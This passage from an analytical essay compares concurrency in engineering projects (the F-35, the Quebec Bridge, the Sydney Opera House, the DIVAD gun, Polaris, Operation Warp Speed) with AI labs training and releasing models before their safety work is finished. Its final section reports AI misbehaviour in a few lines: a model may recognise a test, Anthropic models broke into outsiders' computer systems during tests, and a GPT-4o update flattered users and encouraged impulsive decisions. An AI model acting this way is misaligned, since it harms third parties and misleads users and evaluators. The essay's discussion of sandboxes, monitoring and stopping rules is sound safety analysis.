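Auditors can also add up the repairs on a single programme. The F-35 fighter is the most expensive US weapons programme, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, has reviewed it regularly since 2001. According to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2023), the Pentagon began development in 2001 without a solid design or enough knowledge of the critical technologies. It then had aircraft built while engineers were still refining and testing key components.

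In April 2016 the Pentagon estimated that concurrency had cost the F-35 programme nearly $2 billion. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Modernization Program At Risk of Repeating F-35 Acquisition Mistakes, GAO Says* reports this figure and a total overrun of $104 billion, or 45% of the original estimate. The direct cost of concurrency, mainly retrofits to aircraft already built, was therefore about 2% of the overrun.

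The United States removed Turkey from the programme in 2019 for buying Russian radar systems. By 2022, finding new suppliers for the parts made in Turkey had cost nearly $1.4 billion, almost as much as the Pentagon's figure for the cost of concurrency.

GAO nevertheless names high concurrency, along with inadequate knowledge at the start, as a major cause of the programme's cost growth and delays. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a retrofit bill leaves out the disruption to a production line when a design changes, the months that aircraft spend in workshops instead of squadrons, the cost of keeping several versions in service, and the problems that the armed forces live with because they are too expensive to fix.

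The estimated cost of overlap can depend heavily on which costs are counted. A count of retrofits, for example, would leave out all the extra maintenance on the aircraft's engine. The aircraft's systems need more cooling than its designers planned for, so the engine has to work harder and wears out sooner. GAO puts the extra maintenance at $38 billion over the life of the fleet, about nineteen times the 2016 estimate for concurrency. The programme identified the problem in 2008, two years after production began. How much of the $38 billion to blame on overlap is debatable, since equipment added later also needs cooling, and a sequential programme might have made the same mistake about the engine.

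GAO's broader judgement is also limited because it doesn't separate the overrun due to concurrency from the overrun due to poor knowledge, which is hard to do. A programme that starts with an immature design will go over budget whatever its schedule, but concurrency determines how many aircraft the factory has built by the time engineers find the faults.

In 2022 GAO calculated that, at the pace of buying at the time, the Pentagon would buy about a third of its planned F-35s before the programme passed its final production milestone. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025) reports that the original development programme ended in March 2024, more than ten years late. The estimated cost of developing and buying the aircraft, including inflation, rose from $233 billion in 2001 to $485 billion by December 2023.

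The upgrade programme, Block 4, has repeated part of the pattern. In 2017 GAO warned that the new processor Block 4 depended on might not be ready for the first set of improvements, and urged the Pentagon to finish developing and testing each set before buying it. By 2025, Block 4 was more than $6 billion over its original estimate and at least five years late, even though the Pentagon had decided to cut some of its planned features. In 2024 the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, delivered 110 aircraft, all late, by an average of 238 days. The main cause of these delays was the hardware and software package that includes the new processor.

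### When difficult projects choose overlap

Sponsors choose overlap, and they may choose it for projects that would have gone over budget anyway, so more data alone would not make comparisons between projects reliable. Glass recounts that the American military has favoured concurrency in wars and emergencies, when it needed new technology quickly. The atom bomb is one example.

Suppose there are 10 difficult programmes and 10 easy ones. The difficult programmes go 60% over budget and the easy ones 20%, whether or not they use overlap. If 8 of the difficult programmes use overlap but only 2 of the easy ones do, the overlapped programmes will average 52% over budget and the sequential ones 28%. An analyst who compared the two averages would wrongly attribute 24 percentage points of cost growth to overlap.

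Delays can also cause overlap. Glass notes that programme managers may turn to concurrency to make up for earlier delays.

The choice of projects can also make overlap look better than it is. If sponsors follow Designing Buildings' advice on when to fast-track, fast-tracked buildings will be easier than average, and their good results will be partly due to that. The same may be true of the missile programmes that advocates of concurrency cite, including Polaris, Minuteman and Pershing I.

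To measure what overlap costs, an analyst would need to see the same project done with and without it. As a partial substitute, Glass suggested that the Pentagon draw up a second plan for each important concurrent programme, with as little overlap as possible, and update it as the real programme produced new information. Congress could then see what concurrency was supposed to gain and, later, roughly what it had cost. The Pentagon gave Congress no such alternative when it proposed a concurrent programme in the 1980s. Fazio and colleagues' objection to imaginary projects applies to Glass's second plan too, although a plan that officials write in advance and revise along the way is harder to skew towards a chosen conclusion than one invented afterwards.

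Selection weakens any claim based on comparing averages, including the claims that concurrency raises cost growth and that design-build contracts reduce it. It matters much less for a retrofit bill, because however difficult the F-35 was, the Pentagon would not have had to modify aircraft it had not yet built. The $2 billion is therefore reasonable evidence of a real cost, though not of the net cost, which would have to subtract whatever the armed forces gained by having the aircraft sooner.

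The evidence is too weak to give a sponsor a standard percentage to add to its budget for overlap. Sequential projects also have large overruns, which is evidence against the idea that overlap explains most of them. Overlap may still be unsafe, because a study of 14 programmes could easily miss a serious effect. The sponsor's own result may also be far from the average. Fewer than one in two hundred of a contractor's mistakes can account for a third of its losses, and one artillery shell can change the ranking of a whole group of weapons.

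## What structural surprises come to light after building has begun?

A structural surprise is the discovery, after building has begun, that much of the finished work rests on a false assumption. Ordinary rework, such as rehanging a badly hung door at the town's school, leaves the rest of the building unaffected. But if the contractor finds an old mine shaft under the school when three floors are up, every wall above the shaft is in doubt, however well the builders made it.

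The work already done also changes how people respond to the flaw. Suppose, with invented numbers, that moving the school away from the shaft would have cost £100,000 before building began, and that making the ground safe under the half-built school costs £3 million. The town would have paid the £100,000 without much argument. At £3 million, its officials will ask whether the shaft is really so dangerous. They have a good reason to ask, since a remedy can cost more than it is worth, and a bad one, since closing the site means admitting they started too soon. It can be hard even for the officials to tell which reason decided the matter.

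Investigators and historians have documented four well-known cases. They are well known partly because they went badly, so they show how a structural surprise unfolds but not how often overlap leads to one.

### The Quebec Bridge

The railway bridge over the St Lawrence at Quebec was to have the longest cantilever span in the world. In a cantilever bridge, an arm reaches out over the water from each main pier, and the two arms hold up a "suspended span" between them. An "anchor arm" reaches back from each pier to the shore to balance the load, so it has to be strong enough for everything that builders later hang on the other side of the pier.

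Theodore Cooper, the bridge company's consulting engineer, recommended in 1900 lengthening the Quebec Bridge's main span from 1,600 to 1,800 feet. Griggs explains in *Quebec Bridge, The First Failure, 1907* that Cooper wanted to save time and money on the piers. The company had little money, so serious design work did not begin until 1903, when the government offered its backing and the engineers were suddenly in a hurry.

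According to the Royal Commission's *Quebec Bridge Inquiry Report* (1908), the contractor, the Phoenix Bridge Company, began making steel for the anchor arm in July 1904. In October its chief engineer, John Deans, asked the government to approve the arm's main members. He explained that his staff had not finished the stress calculations for the rest of the bridge, which meant the company was making the arm before it knew the full load the arm would have to support.

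The designers had to estimate the bridge's weight, and their estimate was too low. According to Griggs, Peter Szlapka, who led the design at Phoenix, kept the old weights for the cantilever arm and the suspended span when the bridge grew longer. In April 1904 he told the bridge company to expect at most 62.7 million pounds of steel. The completed drawings came to 73.3 million pounds, 17% more.

The commissioners regarded a wrong first estimate of the weight as more or less unavoidable, but they blamed the engineers for not checking it. By early 1905 the drawings of the anchor arm were complete enough to calculate its weight to within a percent or two. The factory had made only a small part of the steel, and nobody had put up any of the main spans. But nobody calculated the weight, and the commissioners thought this was partly because the factory was demanding drawings.

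Cooper learned of the error in February 1906 from an inspector's report on the steel. By then the factory had made the whole anchor arm, and six of its ten panels were in place. He estimated that the extra weight would raise the stresses by 7% to 10%, concluded that there was "no remedy" and that the bridge would still be safe, and let the work continue. But his specification had already used up much of the usual margin by allowing stresses of up to 24,000 pounds per square inch, when the normal limit, by Griggs's account, was 16,000. The commissioners later said that the weight error alone was enough to condemn the bridge.

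In August 1907, as the suspended span was being built out over the river, inspectors reported bends in the lower chords, the members that carry compression along the bottom of the bridge's arms. The engineers spent three weeks writing to each other about the cause. Deans thought the factory had bent the steel before shipping it. Cooper suspected that something had hit it during erection. Norman McLure, the bridge company's inspector on site, was fairly sure that the steel had been straight until it came under load. On 27 August he measured a rib that was 2¼ inches out of line, up from ¾ inch a little over a week earlier.

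The contractor's foreman announced that he would stop work, then changed his mind overnight. Edward Hoare, the bridge company's chief engineer, asked him to carry on. Hoare wrote to Cooper that a halt would have a very bad "moral effect" and that they might lose their workers for the season. McLure took a train to New York and reached Cooper on the morning of 29 August. Cooper telegraphed Phoenix's office in Pennsylvania, but Legion Magazine reports that nobody passed the message on to Quebec. The bridge fell at about 5:30 that afternoon and killed 75 men.

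The overlap between design and construction was only one cause of the Quebec Bridge's collapse. The commissioners traced it to the defective design of the lower chords, which failed under less than their intended load. The abstract of *Collapse of the Quebec Bridge, 1907* attributes it more specifically to the latticing, the light bars that held the plates of each chord together. The latticing could have been just as weak if the engineers had finished the design before anyone cut steel. Nobody at the time knew enough about how such large steel columns behave, and the designers had not run the experiments that might have shown them.

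Overlap explains much of the weight error. It is also why Cooper heard about the error only when correcting it would have meant scrapping a finished arm.

A second opinion might have caught both faults. In July 1903 the government's chief railway engineer proposed hiring a bridge expert to examine each drawing. Cooper objected that this would make him a subordinate, and Deans complained that it would halt the work. The government dropped the idea within a month, and its approval of the drawings became a formality.

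### The Sydney Opera House

Work on the Sydney Opera House began in March 1959, when nobody knew what its roof would weigh. The Danish architect Jørn Utzon had won the design competition with sketches of large concrete shells. The engineer Ove Arup had warned him early on that the shells would be hard to calculate, as ASCE's *Australia's Sydney Opera House hits all the right notes* (2022) recounts. According to the Sydney Opera House's *Construction begins*, the engineers knew only roughly where the roof would meet the base. But the premier of New South Wales, Joseph Cahill, feared that opponents would block the project if it waited.

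The plan for the Sydney Opera House was to build the base first, then the shells and finally the interior. The B1M's *Sydney Opera House* reports that builders put in the columns for the roof before anyone had designed the roof. According to Arup's *Sydney Opera House*, Utzon and Arup worked through 12 schemes for the shells before they found one that worked, in which every shell is part of the same sphere. The existing columns were too weak for that design. Designing Buildings' *Sydney Opera House* notes that builders had to replace them.

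Overlap is more clearly to blame here than in the other three cases, because the engineers could have sized the columns correctly if they had waited for the roof design. Google Arts & Culture's *The Surprising Story of the Sydney Opera House's Construction* says instead that builders had cut corners. They may have, but columns designed for an unknown load could easily have been too weak even with perfect workmanship.

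Some of the trouble had other causes. The competition organisers had assumed that the site was solid sandstone, but it was loose, waterlogged sediment, and the builders had to sink about 700 concrete shafts that nobody had budgeted for. A proper survey would have revealed the sediment, but the shafts would have cost money on any schedule. Bad weather also caused delays, although The B1M attributes most of the 47 weeks lost by 1961 to missing designs. The base was finished in February 1963, two years later than planned.

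The Sydney Opera House is in one respect a weak example of a structural surprise, because the engineers knew from the start that they were guessing the load. Cahill could have delayed construction. He died seven months after work began, having asked his public works minister from his deathbed not to let the project fail, and by then it was hard to stop. Architectural Record reports that costs and delays kept growing and contributed to Utzon's resignation in 1966. The flaw in the base was expensive, but the builders corrected it, so nobody had to decide whether to accept it.

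### The DIVAD gun

In 1977 the US Army set out to get a new anti-aircraft gun into service in six and a half years. The DIVAD, or Sergeant York, was supposed to protect front-line troops from helicopters and low-flying aircraft. GAO's *Sergeant York* (1986) describes how the Army hoped to save time by combining an existing tank chassis with proven radar and guns. The Army assumed that parts that worked separately would work together without much trouble, and it planned to put off most testing until production had begun.

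The contract with Ford Aerospace gave the Army three chances to order guns at fixed prices, on set dates a year apart that did not depend on how well the gun performed. The Army ordered the first 50 guns in May 1982, three months after GAO's *Tests and Evaluations Still in Progress Should Indicate Division Air Defense Gun's Potential Effectiveness* warned that nobody could yet reliably assess the weapon.

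The Army had planned a seven-month reliability test of the Sergeant York gun, but the testers gave up after three failed attempts to show that the prototype was ready. In *The Army Should Confirm Sergeant York Defense Gun's Reliability and Maintainability* (1983), GAO urged the Army to confirm the gun's reliability before ordering any more, but the Army ordered another 96.

Pentagon officials told GAO that the technical risks were too small to justify a delay, and that waiting would mean losing a good price. The fixed prices did control costs, which is unusual for a new weapon, and GAO credits the Army for this. But the prices also pressured officials to keep ordering a gun they knew had faults.

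The gun's first test in realistic battlefield conditions took place in spring 1985, in the fourth year of production. Helicopters could stay out of the gun's range and still fire on the troops it was protecting. The Army required the gun to be available 90% of the time, but it was available 64% of the time at best, and an estimated 33% after counting time spent waiting for parts and paperwork.

The Army nevertheless concluded that the gun was much better than the one it would replace. A new test office under the Secretary of Defense looked at the same data and found the gun ineffective. The Secretary, Caspar Weinberger, cancelled the programme that August. The Army had ordered 146 of a planned 614 guns and received 64. Time's *Son of the Sergeant York* puts the money spent at $1.8 billion.

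GAO did not think the rushed schedule had caused the technical faults, since any complex weapon can have them. It objected that the schedule left few opportunities to find and fix them before the Army committed itself. The same report's comparison with a rocket launcher, the Multiple Launch Rocket System, supports this view. The Army used a similar approach for the launcher and had it in service in just over six years. But the launcher was simpler, because it did not have to track moving targets, and its schedule included realistic testing before full production. As with the F-35, overlap mainly affected how many weapons the Army had ordered before the decisive tests.

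### The V.C. Summer reactors

Two South Carolina utilities, SCE&G and the state-owned Santee Cooper, hired Westinghouse and the construction firm CB&I to build two reactors at the V.C. Summer nuclear station. The construction plan assumed that crews could build what the drawings showed. In 2015 the utilities' lawyers brought in another large contractor, Bechtel, to find out how the project was going.

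Bechtel's *V.C. Summer Nuclear Generating Station Units 2 & 3 Project Assessment Report* (2016) found that crews often could not build from the drawings they received. The designers had specified such intricate steel reinforcement and tight tolerances that workshops repeatedly had to request changes. From May to September 2015, these requests came in faster than the engineers could deal with them. Bechtel expected the problem to continue when crews moved on from concrete to pipes and cables, because their supports were also complicated.

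The official figures were more optimistic. Westinghouse had declared its detailed design complete in April 2015, but in September it reported that the design was 94.3% done and called the remainder "engineering debt". CB&I reported that its share was 82.5% done. Bechtel estimated that the two companies still had 15 to 18 months of detailed design left, and counted more than 1,000 holds on drawings. This resembles the 90% syndrome that Ford and Sterman found in chip design, except that here crews were already pouring concrete from the drawings.

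The utilities could have halted construction when Bechtel delivered its final report in February 2016. Utility Dive reports that they kept promoting the reactors as cost-effective for months afterwards. According to Wilks (2017), SCE&G's parent company, SCANA, did not show the report to state utility regulators and claimed it was a confidential legal document.

Federal inspectors were on site throughout. According to the NRC, the national nuclear regulator, its construction inspections in 2016 were meant to verify that the builders were following the approved design, but a builder can do that and still run out of time and money. ConstructConnect reports that the owners abandoned the reactors in the summer of 2017, when they were about one-third complete, and left customers paying for them.

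Bechtel listed many causes besides the unfinished design. The schedule was unrealistic, the contract gave the builders little reason to care about the owners' goals, and Westinghouse and CB&I disagreed over money. SCE&G had 17 people to oversee the work of nearly 800 engineers. Bechtel builds nuclear plants itself, so it was not a disinterested judge, and it did not verify most of the information it received.

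Later events also suggest that overlap was not enough to make the project fail. Westinghouse filed for bankruptcy in March 2017, which left the owners to finish the job at their own risk. Two more reactors of the same standard design were also under construction at Vogtle, in Georgia. Their owners kept going and completed them in 2023 and 2024, years late and far over budget.

### Why nobody stopped in time

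In three of the four cases, people saw the warning signs and found a reason to tolerate them. Cooper decided a 7% increase in stress would not be fatal. When the DIVAD prototype proved unfit for its reliability test, defence officials said constant testing had nearly worn out some of its parts. Westinghouse treated more than a year of missing design work as a small backlog.

Arthur Birks, Phoenix's engineer at the Quebec site, had grounds for insisting that the bent chord had always been bent. He knew how carefully his colleagues had worked, and he could calculate that the stresses were still far below the planned maximum. The Royal Commission thought his confidence in his colleagues was normal, but it also concluded that he understood the bridge was doomed if the bends were new. As the implications of the evidence grew worse, he had more reason to look for a harmless explanation.

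A second common problem was that the people with the evidence could not stop the work. McLure had the measurements in Quebec, but the engineer with the authority to decide was in New York. GAO could advise the Army to wait but could not block an order. The South Carolina agencies had power over what SCE&G charged its customers but did not have Bechtel's report.

Getting the evidence to someone with the authority to stop work would not always have been enough. Cooper knew about the weight error in February 1906, and everyone on the project deferred to him, but he let the work continue. He had approved the faulty calculations himself, so stopping would have meant condemning his own work as well as a large amount of finished steel.

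The DIVAD is the only one of the four that ended because someone with no stake in the design examined the evidence and reported to an official who could cancel it. By the time Congress created Weinberger's test office in September 1983, the Army had ordered all 146 guns.

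## When has starting early worked?

The best-known successes of starting production early are the American ballistic missiles of the 1950s and 1960s, which the armed forces committed money to producing before anyone knew whether they would work. In 2020 the US government took a similar risk with COVID-19 vaccines, but it gave none to the public until a regulator had reviewed the trial results.

### Polaris, Minuteman and Pershing I

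The clearest case is the Army's Pershing I missile. Glass reports that the Pentagon approved its production more than two years before field tests began. The missile still met its most important goals for timing, performance and deployment, without significant delays or cost increases.

Glass is more cautious about the Navy's Polaris and the Air Force's Minuteman, listing them as programmes others had cited as successes. Both examples come from the Defense Science Board's *Report of the Acquisition Cycle Task Force* (1978), which argued that some of the most concurrent programmes were also among the best at meeting their goals.

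In December 1956 the Secretary of Defense authorised Polaris, a missile that a submarine could fire from under water. The first test launch failed in September 1958, and *Lockheed UGM-27 Polaris* lists five more failures before the first full success in April 1959. Meanwhile the Navy was adapting an attack submarine, already under construction, to carry the missile. It commissioned the submarine as the USS George Washington in December 1959. According to Time's *The Watch Is Set*, the Navy had launched three more Polaris submarines before the missile was ready for service.

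If the underwater launch had failed, the Navy would have had four expensive submarines and no missiles for them. The launch succeeded in July 1960, and the George Washington left on patrol that November with 16 missiles. According to the Naval Submarine League, the whole effort took just under four years.

Engineers had to rework some of their own fixes. FAS's *Polaris A1* describes a test flight on which the second stage overheated. Engineers responded by covering the end of the motor with a continuous layer of insulation. On later flights the ports meant to cut the motor's thrust failed to open, probably because of the new insulation, and the spent stage bumped into the warhead's re-entry vehicle. The engineers then scored the insulation around each port.

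Polaris was also early partly because the Navy was willing to deploy a weaker missile first. The planned range was 1,500 nautical miles, but the first version reached only about 1,000. A longer-range version, the A-2, was already in development, and a submerged submarine first fired one in October 1961.

Minuteman came from the Air Force's Ballistic Missile Division, which had worked out its methods on three earlier missiles, Atlas, Thor and Titan. *History of Concurrency* (Foote, 1986), a master's thesis by an Air Force captain, describes these methods. The division had the Air Force's top priority, its own contracts office and a short route to the Secretary of Defense. Its programme offices had only 46 staff in mid-1957. The division paid for at least one alternative approach to each technology that needed a big advance. Suppliers tested the smallest parts first, then the components made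 from them, then whole systems. Engineers built the test parts with production tools so the results would apply to the final missile.

The Defense Science Board also credits financial reserves and backups for risky subsystems with helping the early missile programmes succeed. It argues that overlap forces managers to set dates for freezing the design and to control any later changes. Submarine builders, for example, can then rely on the dimensions of a missile that is still being tested.

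Atlas entered service in five years, although the scientists who recommended it had expected it to take six to eight. The first Thor missile came off the production line eleven months after the programme began.

Foote compares these programmes with two cruise missiles, Snark and Navaho, which the Air Force developed in the same period for a similar purpose. Neither had alternatives for its riskiest parts, and their managers overlapped the work mostly as an unplanned response to delays. Snark finished six years late, and Navaho was three years behind when the Air Force cancelled it. The comparison is useful because the sponsor and period were the same, but it doesn't isolate the effect of planning, since the ballistic missiles also had higher priority and more freedom from outside interference.

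### How writers select the successes

People still discuss Polaris largely because it succeeded. The standard history is Sapolsky's *The Polaris System Development* (1972). Pryce's review in *The Defense Acquisition Professional Reading List* (2011) calls it a "success study" because Sapolsky set out to describe a government programme that had worked. The Defense Science Board's task force also had reasons to view Polaris favourably. Three of its members worked for the Lockheed division that built the missile, and two worked for Boeing, which built Minuteman.

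Failures from the same era are just as easy to list. The C-5 transport aircraft went into production in 1968 after a shortened development phase. Glass recounts that its wings cracked in July 1969, six months after the Air Force agreed to buy a second batch. The Pentagon cancelled the Skybolt missile because it cost too much, and gave up on the Cheyenne helicopter in favour of another design. Foote adds that the German V-2 rocket of the Second World War went into production so early that it needed more than 65,000 engineering changes.

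The missile programmes show that heavy overlap can succeed even with difficult technology, but not how often it does. Glass's own statistics on 14 programmes, though weak, are a better guide to the success rate.

### Operation Warp Speed

In May 2020 the US government announced Operation Warp Speed, a partnership between its health and defence departments to produce 300 million doses of COVID-19 vaccine, with the first available by January 2021.

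Companies usually run vaccine trials one after another. A small trial checks for side effects, a medium-sized one looks for signs that the vaccine works, and a large one measures how well it protects people. According to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), two vaccine companies said they normally work this way partly to limit their financial risk. The later trials are the most expensive, and the results of each trial help a company decide whether to pay for the next.

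The government took over much of that risk, committing about $13 billion by the end of 2020. Companies began making vaccines on a large scale while their trials were still running. By January 2021, five of the six companies had started, but only two had permission to supply the public. If the other three vaccines had failed, their doses would have been worthless.

Like the missile programmes, Warp Speed paid for alternatives. It backed six vaccines on three platforms, which are general methods of provoking an immune response. Suppose each vaccine had a 40% chance of working in time (an invented figure). If their outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one would work was 1 − 0.6⁶, or 95%. But if the two vaccines on each platform always succeeded or failed together, it was only 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. Adding a vaccine on a new platform therefore helps more than adding a second one on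 the same platform.

Using three platforms did not remove every shared risk, because all six vaccines trained the immune system to recognise the same protein on the surface of the virus. If that protein had been the wrong target, all six might have failed together.

The companies also shortened the research. Some combined trial phases, and some ran animal studies alongside human trials. But every company collected early safety and antibody data from a small group before starting a large trial. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, authorised two vaccines in December 2020. Trials had shown both to be about 95% effective, and researchers had monitored volunteers for about two months after their second dose. The first members of the public received a vaccine on 14 December, less than a year after scientists sequenced the virus's genes.

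Production was slower than planned. By the end of January 2021 the two authorised companies had released 63.7 million doses, about a third of what they had to deliver by the end of March. But because manufacturing had started early, vaccination could begin within days of the FDA's decision.

### Money at risk and people at risk

Operation Warp Speed separated two decisions that sponsors often combine: when to make a product and when to let people depend on it. The US government paid to manufacture COVID-19 vaccines early, but a regulator decided when the public could get them, based on trial results.

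A sponsor can reasonably estimate whether the first decision, to make doses early, is worth the money. Suppose that making doses early costs $500 million and that the vaccine has a 40% chance of working. If the vaccine works, the sponsor would have had to buy the doses eventually, so it wastes the money only if the vaccine fails. The expected waste is 0.6 × $500 million, or $300 million. If early production brings a working vaccine three months sooner, the expected gain is 0.4 × 3, or 1.2 months of protection. The expected gain outweighs the expected waste if a month of protection is worth more than $250 million, and in a severe pandemic it is worth far more.

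Now suppose the sponsor also gives the doses to ten million people before the results are in, and the vaccine seriously injures one in every 10,000, or 1,000 people. The sponsor can throw away the remaining doses, but that won't help the people already injured.

The same separation is possible with weapons. Foote describes how the American P-47 fighter first flew in 1941, ten months after design work began, and went into production while tests were still revealing faults. The Army paid for several hundred early aircraft that it could not fully use, but it kept them out of combat. The Navy was less cautious with its Polaris missile. According to Strategic Systems Programs, the only American test of an operational ballistic missile with a live nuclear warhead was a Polaris launch from a submarine in May 1962. Crews had been on patrol with these missiles for 18 months by then.

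The two kinds of risk overlap somewhat. Warp Speed's trial volunteers faced some danger, although they had agreed to it and researchers were watching for harm. The public also received the vaccines before the trials had ended, so nobody could yet rule out side effects that take longer to appear. But people would also have died if the vaccines had been delayed. The United States had recorded about 449,000 COVID-19 deaths by early February 2021. The people who took the vaccine were also among those it protected. Exposing people to an unfinished product is much harder to defend when they bear the risk only to save the sponsor time.

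### Five conditions for tolerable overlap

The successes and failures suggest five conditions that make overlap safer, though few programmes have met all five. The conditions come from a handful of cases, mostly weapons programmes, and may apply less well to AI.

Starting early works better when engineers can change one part without rebuilding the others. The first five Polaris submarines went to sea with the A1 missile, and in the mid-1960s the Navy refitted the same hulls for the much later A3. At the Sydney Opera House, by contrast, the new roof design required new columns. Drezner and Simpson (2017), in *Exploring Parallel Development in the Context of Agile Acquisition*, apply the idea to software, where one team can develop the basic architecture separately from the applications that will run on it. Separating parts in this way deliberately reduces what Krishnan and colleagues call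 sensitivity.

Early decisions should also be reversible. A government can discard a batch of vaccine, and the Ballistic Missile Division could switch to its second design for a component. Snark's managers had no second design, so when the technology proved difficult they could only keep trying to make it work. Production decisions are often harder to reverse than they look. Glass notes that the Pentagon cancels few programmes once it has approved even a low rate of production, although a small first order is supposed to keep cancellation possible.

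Mature technology brings fewer surprises. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2025) reviewed seven programmes that began with immature technology on a Pentagon fast track meant to produce results in two to five years. None was ready for production or use when its time on the fast track ended. GAO's summary gives no comparable figure for programmes that began with mature technology, so the size of the difference is unclear.

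Atlas also supports this condition. The Air Force accelerated it in 1954, after a breakthrough in hydrogen bombs made a much lighter warhead possible. A lighter warhead needed less thrust, and its greater power meant the missile could be less accurate. Planners could then build the missile largely with existing technology.

Warp Speed is a partial exception, since two of its three platforms had never produced a licensed vaccine in the United States. It managed that risk by funding several candidates at once and including a proven platform among them. Funding alternatives can evidently make up for some immaturity in the technology, at least with a budget as large as Warp Speed's $13 billion.

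Flaws also need to show up quickly. At 10 aircraft a month, a fault that takes three months to find affects 30 aircraft, and one that takes two years affects 240. Overheating in a rocket usually shows up within minutes, but a crack in an aircraft can take years of flying to form, and a vaccine's side effect can take a year to appear. Glass therefore considers prompt, realistic testing especially important for concurrent programmes. Starting early is least suitable for products whose worst faults are rare or slow to appear.

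Finally, someone must be able and willing to halt the work. The FDA could have refused to authorise a vaccine even after the government had paid for millions of doses. The agency is part of the health department that was helping to run Warp Speed, so it was not completely independent, but the law gave it criteria to apply and the companies had to supply the evidence.

This last condition conflicts with one reason the missile programmes succeeded. Polaris and Atlas had powerful supporters who protected them from interference, but such protection may also remove the people who could have stopped a project. The Defense Science Board found that programmes without strong advocates were more likely to be cancelled, but also that such advocates could keep a programme going long after its technical problems or overruns should have ended it.

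## How far does the comparison with AI hold?

An AI lab can start early on either training or deployment. It can train a model before working out how to keep it safe, as the contractor poured the school's piles before the architect had drawn the top floors. It can also deploy a model before testing it properly, as the US Army ordered anti-aircraft guns before trying them on a realistic battlefield. Most parts of a construction project have a rough counterpart at an AI lab.

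| Construction project | AI lab | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | The lab's management and investors | The lab also designs and builds the model, and usually runs most of the tests |
| Design | Choosing the network, training data and rewards, and planning the safeguards and tests | Engineers can calculate a building's strength from its drawings, but nobody can read a model's abilities from its training plan |
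| Building | Pretraining and reinforcement learning | Training can produce abilities that nobody asked for |
| Inspection and load tests | Evaluation | A model may recognise a test |
| Moving into the ground floor while work continues above | Internal deployment | The model may help to build its successor |
| Handover | Release | A lab can keep changing a model that runs on its own computers |
| Rework | Retraining the model, changing its safeguards, withdrawing it or revising its safety case | The work may take a day, or may be impossible |

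Design at a lab includes training methods and model architecture as well as the filters it adds at the end. Feakins and colleagues suggest that developers could change their training methods to limit what a model can do with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Before developing a new architecture that makes a model's reasoning harder to read, developers could also weigh its risks. A lab that has already trained its model may need another training run to act on either idea.

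### The overlap that a lab cannot avoid

Engineers can calculate how much a bridge will carry before construction starts, but a lab has to train a model at least partly before it can measure what the model can do. Labs can forecast some abilities with scaling laws, which are measured trends linking the size of a training run to a model's performance. These forecasts resemble the tests on steel columns that the Quebec Bridge's designers never ran, since both use small experiments to predict how something much larger will behave.

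Such forecasts can be wrong. The *Risk Report* (2026) from Anthropic, the American lab that makes the Claude models, lists as one limitation of its assessment that relevant abilities might change suddenly with scale. Developers therefore cannot complete a safety case before training, and some of the work on it must overlap with training.

The assessment left for the training and pre-release stages can be quite narrow, though. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) leaves only two tasks for those stages: measuring the model's abilities and open-ended red-teaming, in which testers look for dangers that nobody has listed. For example, a lab might assume that a model can help make a biological weapon only with knowledge from its training. If testers then found that the model could learn what it needed from very long documents in a user's files, the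 lab would have to revise its assessment.

Labs also need a model before they can test its safeguards. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that labs should test each model twice, once without its safeguards to find out what it could do if misused, and once with them to find out whether they work.

Much of the rest can be ready before the main training run:

- **Security.** The lab can restrict who has access to the model and build sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments that limit what a model can reach. Strong protection takes a long time to build, so it makes sense to start here.
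- **Monitoring.** Staff can set up systems to watch the model's actions during training as well as after release.
- **Thresholds.** The lab can decide which test results would call for stronger safeguards, and how strong those safeguards must be.
- **Test plans.** Evaluators can choose their tests and decide how often to repeat them as the training run grows.
- **Stopping rules.** Managers can agree in advance to pause development if the safeguards fall short.

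Campos and colleagues connect the thresholds to the stopping rule. The lab first chooses how much risk it will accept, then sets the protection a model needs at a given level of ability to stay within that limit. In their fictional example, a model that scores 60% on a set of hacking challenges needs a specified level of security to keep the risk of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. If the lab cannot reach that level of security, it stops until it can.

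They also argue for settling these matters early because a team with a release date will be under commercial pressure to compromise. The thresholds have to be precise to withstand that pressure. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 after deciding that it had not crossed the company's next threshold for biological weapons. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the decision but complained that it was unclear what higher score would have changed it. An engineer who loads a pile before deciding how far it may sink has the same problem.

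A lab can also allow for a bad forecast by preparing safeguards for a more capable model than it expects, just as the school's engineer could sink a few spare piles. A lab has to train a model before measuring it, but that doesn't justify training it without security or releasing it before the measurements are finished.

### Harm before handover

An AI model that can run programs and use a network may harm strangers while its developers are still training or testing it. An unfinished school, by contrast, is dangerous mainly to the people building it. The Quebec Bridge killed 75 workers before any train had crossed it. Campos and colleagues likewise say that the safety risks of aircraft emerge once they start flying.

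This has already happened on a small scale. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's models broke into outsiders' real computer systems during tests. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident in July 2026 and concluded that test environments must prevent harm even if the model behaves unexpectedly (AISI, 2026).

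Unlike a load test on a building, testing an AI model can require a more dangerous version than customers will get. To measure how well a model can hack, evaluators have to switch off the safeguards that would make it refuse, which Anthropic describes as standard practice for such tests.

A nuclear reactor is a closer comparison than a school, since its operators must show that commissioning is safe before they begin it. The equivalent for an AI lab is to finish the sandbox and the monitoring before running dangerous tests. If the lab runs the tests while it is still building either one, an error may affect people who never agreed to take part.

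### What a lab can undo

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released an update that made its GPT-4o model sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began restoring the earlier version three days later. The following month, the company said that its standard tests and user trials had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy.

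OpenAI could easily go back to the old version because it still had a copy and ran the model on its own computers. A contractor cannot return a school's foundations to an earlier version. But even OpenAI's rollback was only partial, because it could not take back the advice that people had already received.

Governments can also prompt a withdrawal. According to Bike4Mind's archive page *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, access to those two Anthropic models stopped on 12 June 2026 because of a US export-control directive. This is evidence that a lab can shut off a hosted model when it has to.

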